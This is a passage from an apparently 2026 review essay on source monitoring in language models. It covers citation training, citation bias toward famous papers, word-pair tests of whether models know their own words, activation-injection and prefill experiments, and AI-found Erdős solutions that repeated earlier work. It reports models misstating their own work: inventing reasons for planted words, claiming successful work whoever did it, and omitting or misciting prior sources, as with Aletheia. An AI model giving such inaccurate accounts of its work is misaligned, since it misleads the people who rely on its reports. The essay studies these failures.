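Huang and colleagues gathered tens of thousands of documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and the scientific literature. They added about 7,000 fictional documents that other researchers had written after the models' original training ended. Every document had a unique title, which served as the name of the source. Their main model was Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights. The method has four steps:

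1. **Passive indexing.** The model trains on the documents, with the title after each stretch of text. It therefore learns to predict a title from the text before it.
2. **Active indexing.** The model also trains on exercises that other language models wrote about the documents. Source-to-fact exercises name a title and ask about something in that document. Fact-to-source exercises ask a question that draws on two to four documents, and the answer gives a title after each claim.
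3. **Practice in the format.** The model learns from a few thousand sample questions to cite a title after each statement.
4. **The test.** The model sees only a question. It writes an answer and cites a title without searching for anything.

The software lets the model cite only titles from the collection, so it can't invent a reference. This makes the test similar to the standard one with people, except that the model chooses among tens of thousands of sources instead of two.

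### Equally good answers, much better citations

The table compares three versions of the 7-billion-weight model. The first version skipped steps 1 and 2. Citation precision here is the share of citations that match the document the question was written from.

| | Scientific papers: answer accuracy | Scientific papers: citation precision | Fictional documents: answer accuracy | Fictional documents: citation precision |
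|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No training on the documents** | 65.9% | 0.6% | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| **Passive indexing** | 65.7% | 2.4% | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| **Active indexing** | 66.6% | 32.6% | 31.9% | 24.4% |

On the scientific papers, active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6% and left the answers about as good as before. This is a clear dissociation. After passive indexing, nearly every good answer must have come with the wrong paper. (The accuracy figure for these questions is an average rating by GPT-4.1, rescaled to a percentage, so 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers were right.)

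Whether the passively trained model had source amnesia is less clear. In the first row, the model answered just as well before it trained on the papers, so it either knew these facts already or could work them out. Suppose Anna reads a newspaper full of things she already knows, and someone later marks her wrong whenever she fails to name the article that mentioned them. She would do badly, but not because she had forgotten where she learned them.

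The fictional documents are a fairer test, because their contents can't have been in the model's earlier training data. But passive indexing raised accuracy on those questions by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model had learned almost none of the tested facts, and there were few whose source it could have lost. Active indexing improved both answers and citations, but citations much more. These results show that answering and citing can improve separately, but not that a model learned a new fact from a document and then lost track of the document.

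Models also make the opposite error, naming the right document but giving a wrong answer. After active indexing on the fictional documents alone, the model did this in 6.2% of cases. On trivia questions based on Wikipedia, a much smaller model with no extra training on the articles cited the right article 59.6% of the time but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly. People can rarely do this, but a model can because Wikipedia titles are mostly the names of people, places and things, and a question about a person often reveals the title.

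One test produced good answers with bad citations, and another produced the reverse. Together they do not establish a double dissociation, because they used different models and questions, and easily guessed titles explain much of the second result.

### An unfair comparison with GPT-4.1

Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. Its answers about the scientific papers scored 93.0%, far above the small model's 66.6%, but its citation precision was 0.0%. This looks like an extreme case of knowing facts without their sources, but the two models faced very different tests:

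- GPT-4.1 saw three worked examples, while the small model had trained on the documents and their titles.
- GPT-4.1 could write any title it liked, while the small model could only choose from the list.
- Only one paper counted as correct for each question, though other papers may state the same fact.
- GPT-4.1 rated the answers, including its own.

GPT-4.1 also scored 0.0% on questions about web pages, but it could hardly have learned many of their titles, because a language model had made them up for the experiment. On the Wikipedia questions, where the titles were public and any article that supported the claim counted, its citation precision was 23.0%. The small model's was 20.0% before it trained on the documents and 30.9% after active indexing. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4.1 retains of its sources.

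### Repetition helps with the wrong cue

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues repeated the fictional documents and their titles more often during passive indexing. They then gave the model four kinds of cue and checked whether it ranked the right title first.

| Cue | Passive indexing | Passive indexing with more repetition | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The full document** | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
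| **Part of the document** | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| **A question and the correct answer** | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| **A question and the model's own answer** | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repetition made the model far better at naming a title when it saw the full document, but not when it saw only its own answer. In the second case, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, a difference of 18 questions in 1,000, while the right title was among its top ten choices slightly more often (22.4%, up from 19.6%). These results may be too weak to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that repetition hurt the model's ability to cite.

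This is still a dissociation, and it is more informative than the first. The model must have stored a link between the document and its title, because repetition couldn't have made the title easier to guess from the text. But a single fact from the document wasn't enough for the model to retrieve the title. Better cues also helped Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's listeners, as well as Khalifa and colleagues' model, which produced its own cues by reciting the rest of a document first.

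The model also differed from people in what helped it name sources. In the 1991 study of ageing, extra viewings of the video helped older people name who had stated each fact, without seeing it again during the test. Repetition alone helped them, while the model needed exercises that presented the facts in new words and required it to cite their sources. Paraphrasing the documents without such exercises helped less.

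A larger model didn't make up for missing exercises either. With passive indexing, citation precision on the fictional documents was 1.8%, 2.4% and 2.0% for Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. With active indexing, precision rose with model size, from 10.5% to 24.4% to 30.8%.

The exercises covered the same documents as the test, though not the same questions, so the model had practised citing those documents before the test. Khalifa and colleagues' model had not. The success of active indexing shows that training can build a link from a fact to a title, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training creates one that the model can report.

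### How much of this is guessing?

A model could score well by choosing the title that sounds most like the question. To check this, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each question and its answer from the fictional documents. They then sorted the questions by the rank of the right title.

| How easy the title is to guess | Average rank of the right title | Citation precision |
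|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 2 | 55.9% |
| **Medium** | 10 | 49.6% |
| **Hard** | 60 | 40.1% |
| **Very hard** | 761 | 40.0% |

Guessing helps, since precision was about 16 points higher for the easiest titles than for the hardest, but it can't explain most of the correct citations. Someone who always picked the closest title would be right less than 10% of the time, while the model was right 40% of the time even when hundreds of other titles were closer. A better guesser might be right more often than this measure of closeness suggests, but probably not as often as the model.

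The formula for separating source information from guessing gives a similar answer. It requires the score of a twin model that never saw the documents, and the model in the first row of the earlier table is close to one. That model cited the right fictional document 0.9% of the time, compared with 24.4% after active indexing, so d = (0.244 − 0.009)/(1 − 0.009), or about 0.24. It guesses poorly because it had never seen the titles, but the passively trained model had seen them and still cited the right document only 2.4% of the time. Using that figure instead gives 0.23.

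Guessing seems to matter more for the errors. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to digital technology, the language model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the correct document, "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward". Huang and colleagues call this a "title lure". The language model seems to use a real link to the source when it has one and otherwise pick a plausible title, as people do in the multinomial model.

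This only partly supports the second premise. The plausible errors look like inference from cues, but many of the correct citations may involve no inference, because the exercises trained the model to produce a particular title after a particular fact. The account based on text statistics predicts both results equally well.

### A correct citation can still name the wrong cause

In these tests, a citation counts as correct if the document matches or supports the answer. Such a document is a supporting source, but the model might have given the same answer without it. For example, training on the scientific papers left the quality of the answers almost unchanged, so on average the answers didn't depend on that training. Yet after active indexing, about a third of the model's citations named the right paper, so the model had learned to attach titles to answers it could already give. The original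 training may have included some of the same papers, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they caused the answers.

Chang and colleagues compared supporting and causal sources more directly, using 5,415 facts such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they searched their model's whole training text with an ordinary keyword search and with their influence method. The influence method estimates how training on a passage would change the model's weights, and it ranks the passage higher the more closely that change matches the one that would make the right answer more probable.

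| | Keyword search | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten** | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| **Average rise in the right answer's probability after one more training step on a passage** | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages from the influence method had about two and a half times as much effect on the answer as those from keyword search. The test of effect partly favours the influence method by design, because the method ranks passages by the expected effect of a training step and the test measures the effect of one. This doesn't explain why so many of the influential passages don't state the fact.

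Some of these passages seem to help the model guess. It correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may simply have associated the first name with Ethiopia. If so, it didn't learn the fact from any document, and if asked for its source, it should say that it guessed. Overall, 62% of the influential passages contained at least part of the right answer's name, so many may only have made the model more likely to produce that name.

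Other passages are harder to explain. The top passage for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so passages that say so may have had little effect on it by the end. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and films, which is probably an error by the method.

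Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrows with scale in models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They suggest that better models rely more on passages that contain the fact. If the trend continues, the sources that support an answer and the sources that cause it may be largely the same in the biggest models. However, their largest model completed only 32.4% of the facts correctly on the full set, so it is far from current systems, and three sizes are too few to show where the trend ends.

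Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing makes the two kinds of source the same document, because the model learns each fact alongside the document's title. That is plausible for facts the model is first trained on in the exercises. But their tests measure whether a citation matches or supports an answer, and only a counterfactual test would show whether the cited document caused the answer.

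Whether a cited document caused a model's answer matters little for checking a fact, but more for finding out why the model gives a false answer or whose work it learned from.

### Do models name famous sources too often?

Another bias that models might share with people is crediting whichever source comes to mind most easily. To test for it, researchers need to know how often a model *should* name a famous source. Suppose the *Harbour Gazette* supplied 800 of the 1,000 facts a model knows and the *Valley Post* supplied the other 200. The model has real source information for 30% of the facts from each, and guesses the rest in proportion, saying "*Gazette*" 80% of the time. The results would be:

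- It names the *Gazette* exactly 800 times, so it shows no bias overall.
- It gives the *Post* credit for 112 of the *Gazette*'s 800 facts, or 14%.
- It gives the *Gazette* credit for 112 of the *Post*'s 200 facts, or 56%.

The smaller paper loses most of the credit it is due, even though the model doesn't name the larger one too often. If the model always guessed the *Gazette*, it would name that paper 940 times, which would be a bias.

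Research on citations is only indirect evidence about this, because researchers asked models to supply references, not to say where they learned something. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* looks more closely at the 100 references in Niimi's 2025 study of GPT-4.1. Of these, 15 were correct in every detail, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. References to better-known papers were more accurate, and accuracy began to climb steeply at around 90 citations. Titles and first authors became accurate first, while journals and co-authors were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

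Among the references with some details wrong, fame had almost no correlation with whether the year was right (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a field was most active, much as people infer the date of an event. A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. The four references that the study analyses as typical errors are all dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

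Newer models also name well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audited ten models and found that the real papers they cited had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model. The medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. But the prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which partly explains the high counts.

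The audit's scoring may also exaggerate the bias, since it excluded any reference that didn't closely match a real paper. More than half of the excluded references were probably real papers with garbled details, and models garble obscure papers more often than famous ones. But these exclusions can't explain the differences between models, because the bias was strongest in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which had the fewest references excluded. Those two models also cited sparingly, and a model that cites only the papers it can recall well will mostly cite famous ones, even if fame itself doesn't affect its choices.

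Comparisons with human authors avoid some of these problems. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers when they wrote reference lists. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models filled in citations that researchers had removed from 1,746 papers on language processing, and they chose popular papers more often than the original authors had. Models preferred recent papers in the first comparison and older ones in the second, but they favoured popular papers in both. The second comparison is more convincing because the models and the human authors chose citations for the same places in the text.

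Fame may not be the whole reason for this preference. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each prompt showed a model 30 real papers drawn at random from a set of 120 and asked for a short article citing at most ten of them. To remove the signs of fame, the prompts gave false authors and dates and left out citation counts. The twelve most-cited papers still received between 23.3% and 30.2% of all citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. The models largely favoured the same papers.

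Eight human experts showed no such shared preference. On the prompts they completed, their twelve favourite papers received 18.9% of citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance. But one expert did most of the work, so the result is weak evidence of how much experts in general agree.

The models' preferences came mainly from what the papers were about. When Alemohammad and colleagues had the titles and abstracts reworded, GPT-5 mini's choices hardly changed. When they moved the text of one paper to another paper's entry, the model's preference followed the text. The models tended to favour work on core methods over applications. If people also cite that kind of work more, models would seem to favour famous papers even if fame had no effect on their choices.

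But models may also have learned which kinds of paper people cite, or recognised particular papers from their content, and the experiment can't rule out either. It also left out the most famous papers, since all 120 had between 50 and 500 citations. The papers were in the context window, so the models only had to choose among them. Recalling a source from training is a different task, in which a famous paper is also easier to remember.

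## Whether a model can tell its own words from those it was given

It is hard to test whether a model can name the training document behind an answer, partly because nobody knows for certain which documents the answer depends on. In a conversation, researchers know which words the user supplied and which the model produced, so they can mark any answer about the words' origin as right or wrong. The earlier messages also usually stay in the context window, as if Anna and Tom had discussed the restaurant by text and she still had the messages on her phone.

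Ranjan and colleagues gave their word-pair test of reality monitoring to six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one each of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

### Judging each word straight away

In each trial, the model received either two words and had to copy the second, or one word and a blank that it had to fill with a word of its own. It then rated how related the two words were, labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

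When these questions came straight after each pair, all six models identified every word they had produced. This is weak evidence of source monitoring, because they could still read the blank. They did less well on supplied words. When the questions came one at a time, Llama 3.3 identified 100% of these words, but the smallest Gemma model identified only 47.9%. When all the questions came in one message, Llama 3.3 identified 94.4%.

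Some of these errors were copying errors. When all the questions came in one message, the smallest Gemma model replaced 63% of the supplied words with its own. The scoring still counted "external" as the right answer for the replacements. The model named the right source for all 53 words it did copy. When it was given one question at a time, it copied about 90% of the words but named the right source for only 53.5% of those, so copying errors don't explain all of its mistakes.

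### Judging the words after a delay

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them with blanks, before answering any questions about sources. They were then shown the first word of each pair and asked whether the second had been supplied. In half of the conversations, the models also received feedback after each answer. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

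| | Model's own words | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| **Without feedback** | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| **With feedback** | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| **Overall** | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words in terms of the source monitoring framework, in which words from outside leave more perceptual detail. A simpler explanation is that the models preferred to answer "external". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76.3% of supplied words but also for 61.5% of their own. In the earlier model of memory and guessing, the difference between these figures estimates how often they had real source information, if they had it equally often for both kinds of word:

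d = 0.763 − 0.615 ≈ 0.15

Otherwise, they would have guessed "external" about 72% of the time. With feedback, the same calculation gives d ≈ 0.13 and a 50% rate of guessing "external". On average, then, feedback removed the models' preference for "external" without giving them any more information about the source.

The models differed widely around these averages. Without feedback, most of them barely distinguished the two kinds of word. The exception was Llama 3.3, which with ten pairs scored about 2 on d′, a standard measure of discrimination where 0 means none. That score corresponds to roughly 84% correct for someone who favors neither answer. One of the larger Gemma models called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations and none of them in the other 24. It apparently chose one answer for the whole conversation instead of judging each word.

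### What feedback changed

Feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ from 2.01 to 2.28 with ten pairs. The smallest Gemma model's d′ fell to −0.95, which corresponds to being right about a third of the time. A model that reliably gets the sources backwards seems at first to have some information about them.

But a model could also have got the sources backwards without any memory of them. The feedback named the correct source of the previous word, and each test contained equal numbers of supplied words and the model's own. Every supplied word that had already come up therefore made it more likely that the next word was the model's own. With ten test words in random order, a model that always chose the source named more often so far would be right only about 35% of the time. If it always chose the other source, it would be right about 65% of the time. Nobody has shown that any of the models did this,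 but the possibility means that scores with feedback may not reflect source memory alone. The feedback during the study phase also stated what kind of trial each pair had been, which added a written label that the model could consult later.

Feedback also made the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Their confidence ratings on the six-point scale were 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct.

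Llama 3.3 most clearly combined better accuracy with less informative confidence. With ten pairs and feedback, its confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only about 34% of the time, where 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative. This is partly because the model was generally more confident about one source than the other. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right after feedback.

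### How people do on similar tests

*Monitoring what is real* reports that people mistook items they had imagined for items from the outside world more often than the reverse, whatever form the items took and whatever people did while learning them. One explanation is that when people remember little of the effort of producing a word, they conclude that it came from someone else. The models' errors look similar, but a general preference for one answer would also produce them. The order of the options did not cause this preference, since swapping "external" and "internal" made no reliable difference to accuracy after the delay.

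Relatedness between words affects people and models differently. *The modality effect in false recognition* (2022) explains that people can mistake a related word that only came to mind for one they saw. Related words come to mind with little effort, so people have few signs that they produced the words themselves. The models were slightly more accurate about pairs that they rated as more related, and in the immediate test they also copied those words a little more reliably. A likely reason is that related words are easier for a model to predict, and therefore to copy.

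However, this comparison is imprecise because the models rated relatedness themselves, and they rated their own pairs almost 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the supplied pairs. In a better test, researchers would choose pairs of known relatedness in advance and assign them to the two sources at random. For the blanks, they could vary how strongly the first word suggests a particular answer.

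Feedback seems to help people more consistently. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that feedback about accuracy improved people's source judgements for imagined items and their ability to judge whether they were right. But they compared it with feedback about speed, whereas the model experiment compared feedback with no feedback.

### Forgetting, or failing to look

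The delay in this experiment differs from a delay for a person because the models' earlier pairs and replies were still part of the conversation at the test. When Anna tries to remember a conversation from last week, the words are no longer in front of her. To answer correctly, a model only had to find the message containing the test word and check whether the second word was blank. Its errors may therefore be failures to search the text or to understand the question, and Llama 3.3's much better results show that the task was possible.

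This assumes that the software didn't drop the early messages. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with a program called Ollama and left its context limit at the default. When a conversation exceeds the limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages without warning, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a tutorial on running models locally. Ollama's *Context length* gives the default as about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory, but another Ollama page gives a single default of 4,096.

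Going by the published prompts, a conversation with ten pairs and no feedback would take very roughly 2,000 tokens, and one with twenty pairs and feedback perhaps 7,000. A limit of 4,096 tokens would leave the shorter conversation intact but remove much of the study phase from the longer one. Both would fit easily within a limit of 32,000 or more. If the version of Ollama set the limit by graphics memory, a high limit is more likely, because the larger models need a lot of that memory.

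The results don't show which limit applied, but they suggest that the limit isn't the main explanation, because models did badly even in the short conversations without feedback. Doubling the number of pairs made little difference in conversations without feedback and lowered accuracy somewhat more in those with it. Lost messages could explain that extra drop, but so could the difficulty of searching a longer text. Recording the number of tokens in each conversation would settle the matter.

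Removing the pairs from the context window would make the comparison with human forgetting fairer, but a model whose weights had not changed would then have no record of the conversation and could only guess. Even if the experiment shows poor source monitoring, it tested only six fairly small or older models, so its figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

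All of this evidence comes from what the models wrote. Experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025 also changed a model's internal activity while leaving the conversation as it was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

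A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" would be an odd response to it, or by using its internal activity from before the reply, which reflects what it was about to produce. The transcript is the same either way, so the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

To find out, Lindsey planted false evidence of an intention:

1. He recorded the model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread".
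2. He subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, leaving a pattern specific to bread.
3. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted reply.
4. He asked again whether it had meant to say "bread".

Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason why it had thought of bread. Adding the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the model's activity wasn't enough by itself. Adding the bread pattern after the inserted reply, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't make the model more likely to accept the word either.

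This is stronger evidence about mechanism because the text was the same with and without the bread pattern. Someone who read only the transcript would have had no reason to answer differently, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test, the model was using something an outsider could not see. The experiment also changed a cue chosen in advance, as Henkel and Franklin did when they tested people with lookalike objects.

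It is less clear that the cue was an intention. The bread pattern may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, making "bread" look like a sensible response when the model considered the question afresh. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but this only shows that the pattern hadn't replaced the words. Another worry, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls "causal bypassing", is that changing a model's activity may affect its report without going through the state that the report describes. For example, the pattern might just make anything to do with bread more acceptable. The timing control makes that less likely, since the same pattern had no such effect when it came later.

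The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models. Lindsey tested only 50 sentence-word pairs with very few phrasings of the question, and he stresses that these abilities are unreliable. The result shows what can influence a model's answer, but not how often the model identifies its own words correctly, because users don't normally add patterns to its activations.

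### Swapping the stored question

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a follow-up on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, G. and Lindsey (2026) used activity from real prompts instead of an artificial pattern. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked it to report whether someone had started its answer. In five subject areas where it usually noticed, it gave the correct report a probability between 56% and 99%.

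The researchers then replaced the model's stored activity for the user's question with activity from a different question, "Describe haggis". The probability that the model reported an inserted opening fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, the same replacement could cause the opposite error, making it report an insertion that hadn't happened. This worked in all eight areas they tried, though not always at the same moment.

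The replacement worked even after the whole answer, just before the report. So the model seems to compare its answer with the earlier material when asked about it, which is closer to inferring a source than to reading a label attached to the words.

G. and Lindsey think the stored activity includes the model's intention to write about a particular topic. But their replacement in effect changed the question the model was answering. Anyone would expect an answer to "Describe haggis" to open with haggis and would be suspicious of one about pizza, so an outsider shown the replacement question could make the same errors without knowing anything about the model's intentions. This experiment shows when the comparison takes place, but Lindsey's is better evidence that the model uses information beyond the text.

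They also found that models process their own text differently even when they aren't asked about it. Each of five models was more certain about what would come next when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. This difference seems to depend partly on how surprising the model finds the text. Yet when the researchers transferred only the part of the replaced activity that tracked surprise and uncertainty, the model's report didn't change. A model may therefore have information that distinguishes its own words from others without using it when asked whose words they are.

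### Noticing an odd word without knowing why

Models also make the opposite mistake to the one in the word-pair test, and take responsibility for words they didn't choose. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple questions while a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word. On average, all 19 gave lower probability to the text that followed. But the models said that a word had been replaced in fewer than one reply in a thousand, though some remarked on an odd word in almost half of their replies.

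When they did comment, the models often gave an innocent explanation. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" by mistake, while another blamed a typo in the user's question. Gemma 3 wrote that it had been trying to be playful. These explanations resemble the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's students gave for naming Tide. But nobody had asked the models where the word came from, and the program kept replacing words in their explanations too, so this is a hard test of source monitoring. A model could also reasonably treat the words as its own, since they appeared in its turn.

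A model might detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added patterns for various words to the activity of two large open models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models often answered yes but named the wrong word, and "apple" made up about three quarters of one model's wrong guesses. While its activity was disturbed, that model also sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A general ability to detect something unusual can't fully explain Lindsey's result, though, because in that experiment only the pattern that matched the inserted word made the model accept that word.

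Newer models can sometimes recognise inserted text when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, depending on how they were inserted, and never disowned its own text. Writing style strongly affected these judgements. In longer software tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed, whoever had done it. People make similar errors when they guess where something came from by what seems plausible, but an outsider who knew a model's style and usual standard of work could make the same guesses as the model.

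## Known results that models reproduce without saying so

Models sometimes present a previously published result without mentioning the earlier work. This resembles cryptomnesia, but it is cryptomnesia only if the model had encountered the result before, that encounter influenced its answer, and it sincerely took the result to be new.

### What could count as believing that an idea is new

The last condition is the hardest to apply to a model, because leaving out a source is not the same as believing that there is none. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, observes that models usually avoid claiming a discovery. When users ask, the models report that they searched and found no earlier version, and the users then declare the result new. In such cases it is the user who sincerely believes the result is new, like the scholar whom Earp and colleagues imagined.

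*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how people on social media credited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, one of more than a thousand problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The answer follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and Newman had published in 1977. Erdős posed the problem later, apparently without noticing that his own theorem settled it. When Feng and colleagues gave the problem to a Google system, it repeated the argument from the 1977 paper and cited that paper in its last line.

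A model's nearest equivalent to a sincere belief that an idea is new would be a stable pattern of behaviour. The model would have to call the idea new when asked directly, keep doing so when the question is reworded, and name no source even when the task rewards naming the right one. It would also have to identify other known results as known, because a model that calls everything new may give that answer regardless of the idea. If it names the earlier work as soon as someone asks, the omission may be poor scholarship but isn't cryptomnesia.

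### Seven hundred problems listed as open

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which AI reproduces results it learned in training without crediting them. The warning came from a trial of Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. In December 2025 they gave it the 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open, which means roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

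Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could not give a clear verdict on 12 of them, and graded the other 200 as follows:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these answered a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend.
- The remaining 13 answered the intended question.

Of those 13, four seem to be new solutions to at least part of a problem. Another four were for problems that turned out to have earlier solutions, which Aletheia had not mentioned. For the last five, Aletheia itself identified a published solution.

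The team at one point counted nine new solutions. That number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and to four when the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed, after the paper came out, that another solution matched a known result. The proofs were still correct. The team spent longer working out what was already known, and what Erdős had meant, than checking the mathematics.

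One of the four new solutions, to problem 652, also misnames a source. Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem by Pach and Sharir that the team could not find. The theorem it needed is in a later paper by the same two people and has different exponents.

### Problem 397

Problem 397 concerns the numbers C(k), where C(k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. For example, C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to get the same product from two different sets of these numbers. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, with a formula that works for every k from 3 upwards:

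C(k) × C(2k−2) × C(8k²−8k+2) = C(k−1) × C(2k) × C(8k²−8k+1)

With k = 3, the formula becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). C(50) and C(49) are enormous, but only their ratio matters. Since C(x)/C(x−1) = 4 − 2/x, C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). The left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 times C(49), and the right side is 6 × 924 = 5,544 times C(49).

GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, later found the same counterexample. Then someone noticed that China had used essentially the same problem in 2012 to select its International Mathematical Olympiad team. One commenter on a forum page about that test calls the problem "too easy".

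The only real choice in the formula is the four smaller terms, so two systems could more plausibly reach it independently than its peculiar form suggests. Once a solver has chosen those terms, the two sides differ by a factor of 4 − 1/(2k−1)². To close the gap with two neighbouring terms, C(x) and C(x−1), the solver needs 2/x = 1/(2k−1)², which gives x = 8k²−8k+2. George Harrison's grace note was stronger evidence of copying, because nothing in the melody required it.

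The agreement between the two AI systems is weak evidence of copying, because they may both have found a natural route or both have learned it from discussions of the Chinese problem.

### What a reasoning log can and cannot show

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs to make sure that it had not taken its solutions directly from the earlier ones. The logs record what the system wrote and looked up while it worked, so they would show if it had opened a page containing a solution.

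But a solution learned in training would already have altered the weights, so the system would not need to look it up. The log would show the idea as the next step in the reasoning, just as it would show a new idea. The model might also have learned the solution from another document that repeated it. A log can therefore show that a system used a source, but not that training had no influence.

The four rediscovered solutions differ in how likely such influence is.

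| Problem | Earlier solution | Evidence about influence |
|---|---|---|
| **397** | A 2012 Chinese selection test | The problem had been public for years. |
| **659** | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | Aletheia did not open the post while working, and it covered a case that the post leaves out. |
| **935** | A comment of 20 November 2025 on another problem's page | The comment appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Aletheia did not open the page. |
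| **1089** | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia never opened the paper but often mentioned its sequel. |

Feng and colleagues consider problem 1089 a "very likely" case of subconscious plagiarism. Aletheia cited the sequel for half of its proof, so it clearly drew on the same line of work. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark, but according to Feng and colleagues, human experts found it.

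Problem 935 is the strongest evidence for independent rediscovery. Aletheia used the same construction as a comment by van Doorn that it could not have learned in training and did not look up. However, experts already knew the general method, so the model had probably learned parts of it elsewhere.

### How often do earlier solutions turn up?

In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) summarise a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. Their table covers cases in which people contributed little.

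| Comparable earlier literature | Problems |
|---|---|
| **None found** | 57 |
| **Found afterwards** | 24 |
| **Known beforehand** | 37 |

Of the roughly 80 problems in the first two rows, about 30% turned out to have precedents. This figure is rough because the register omits failed attempts, mixes complete solutions with partial and unverified ones, and can list a problem in more than one category. Terence Tao, the mathematician who started the register, warns that literature searches have often been incomplete, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

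The 57 may shrink as people keep looking for earlier solutions. Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians generally accepted an AI had solved on its own. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member with a strong record of finding earlier solutions searched for one without success, though nobody can prove that none exists. Even if the solution is new, its argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, according to Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the AI solution and is one of Feng's co-authors.

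Mathematicians who try to choose problems with unpublished solutions can overlook work that is already public. Eleven mathematicians set problems for a challenge called First Proof, using ones whose solutions they had not published. Scientific American reports that a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem soon turned up in an archived copy of his own website.

A precedent alone isn't evidence of copying, though, because simple solutions that are easy to overlook in the literature are also easy to rediscover. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had already found many of the AI solutions and thought them too minor to publish.

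### Borrowed research ideas

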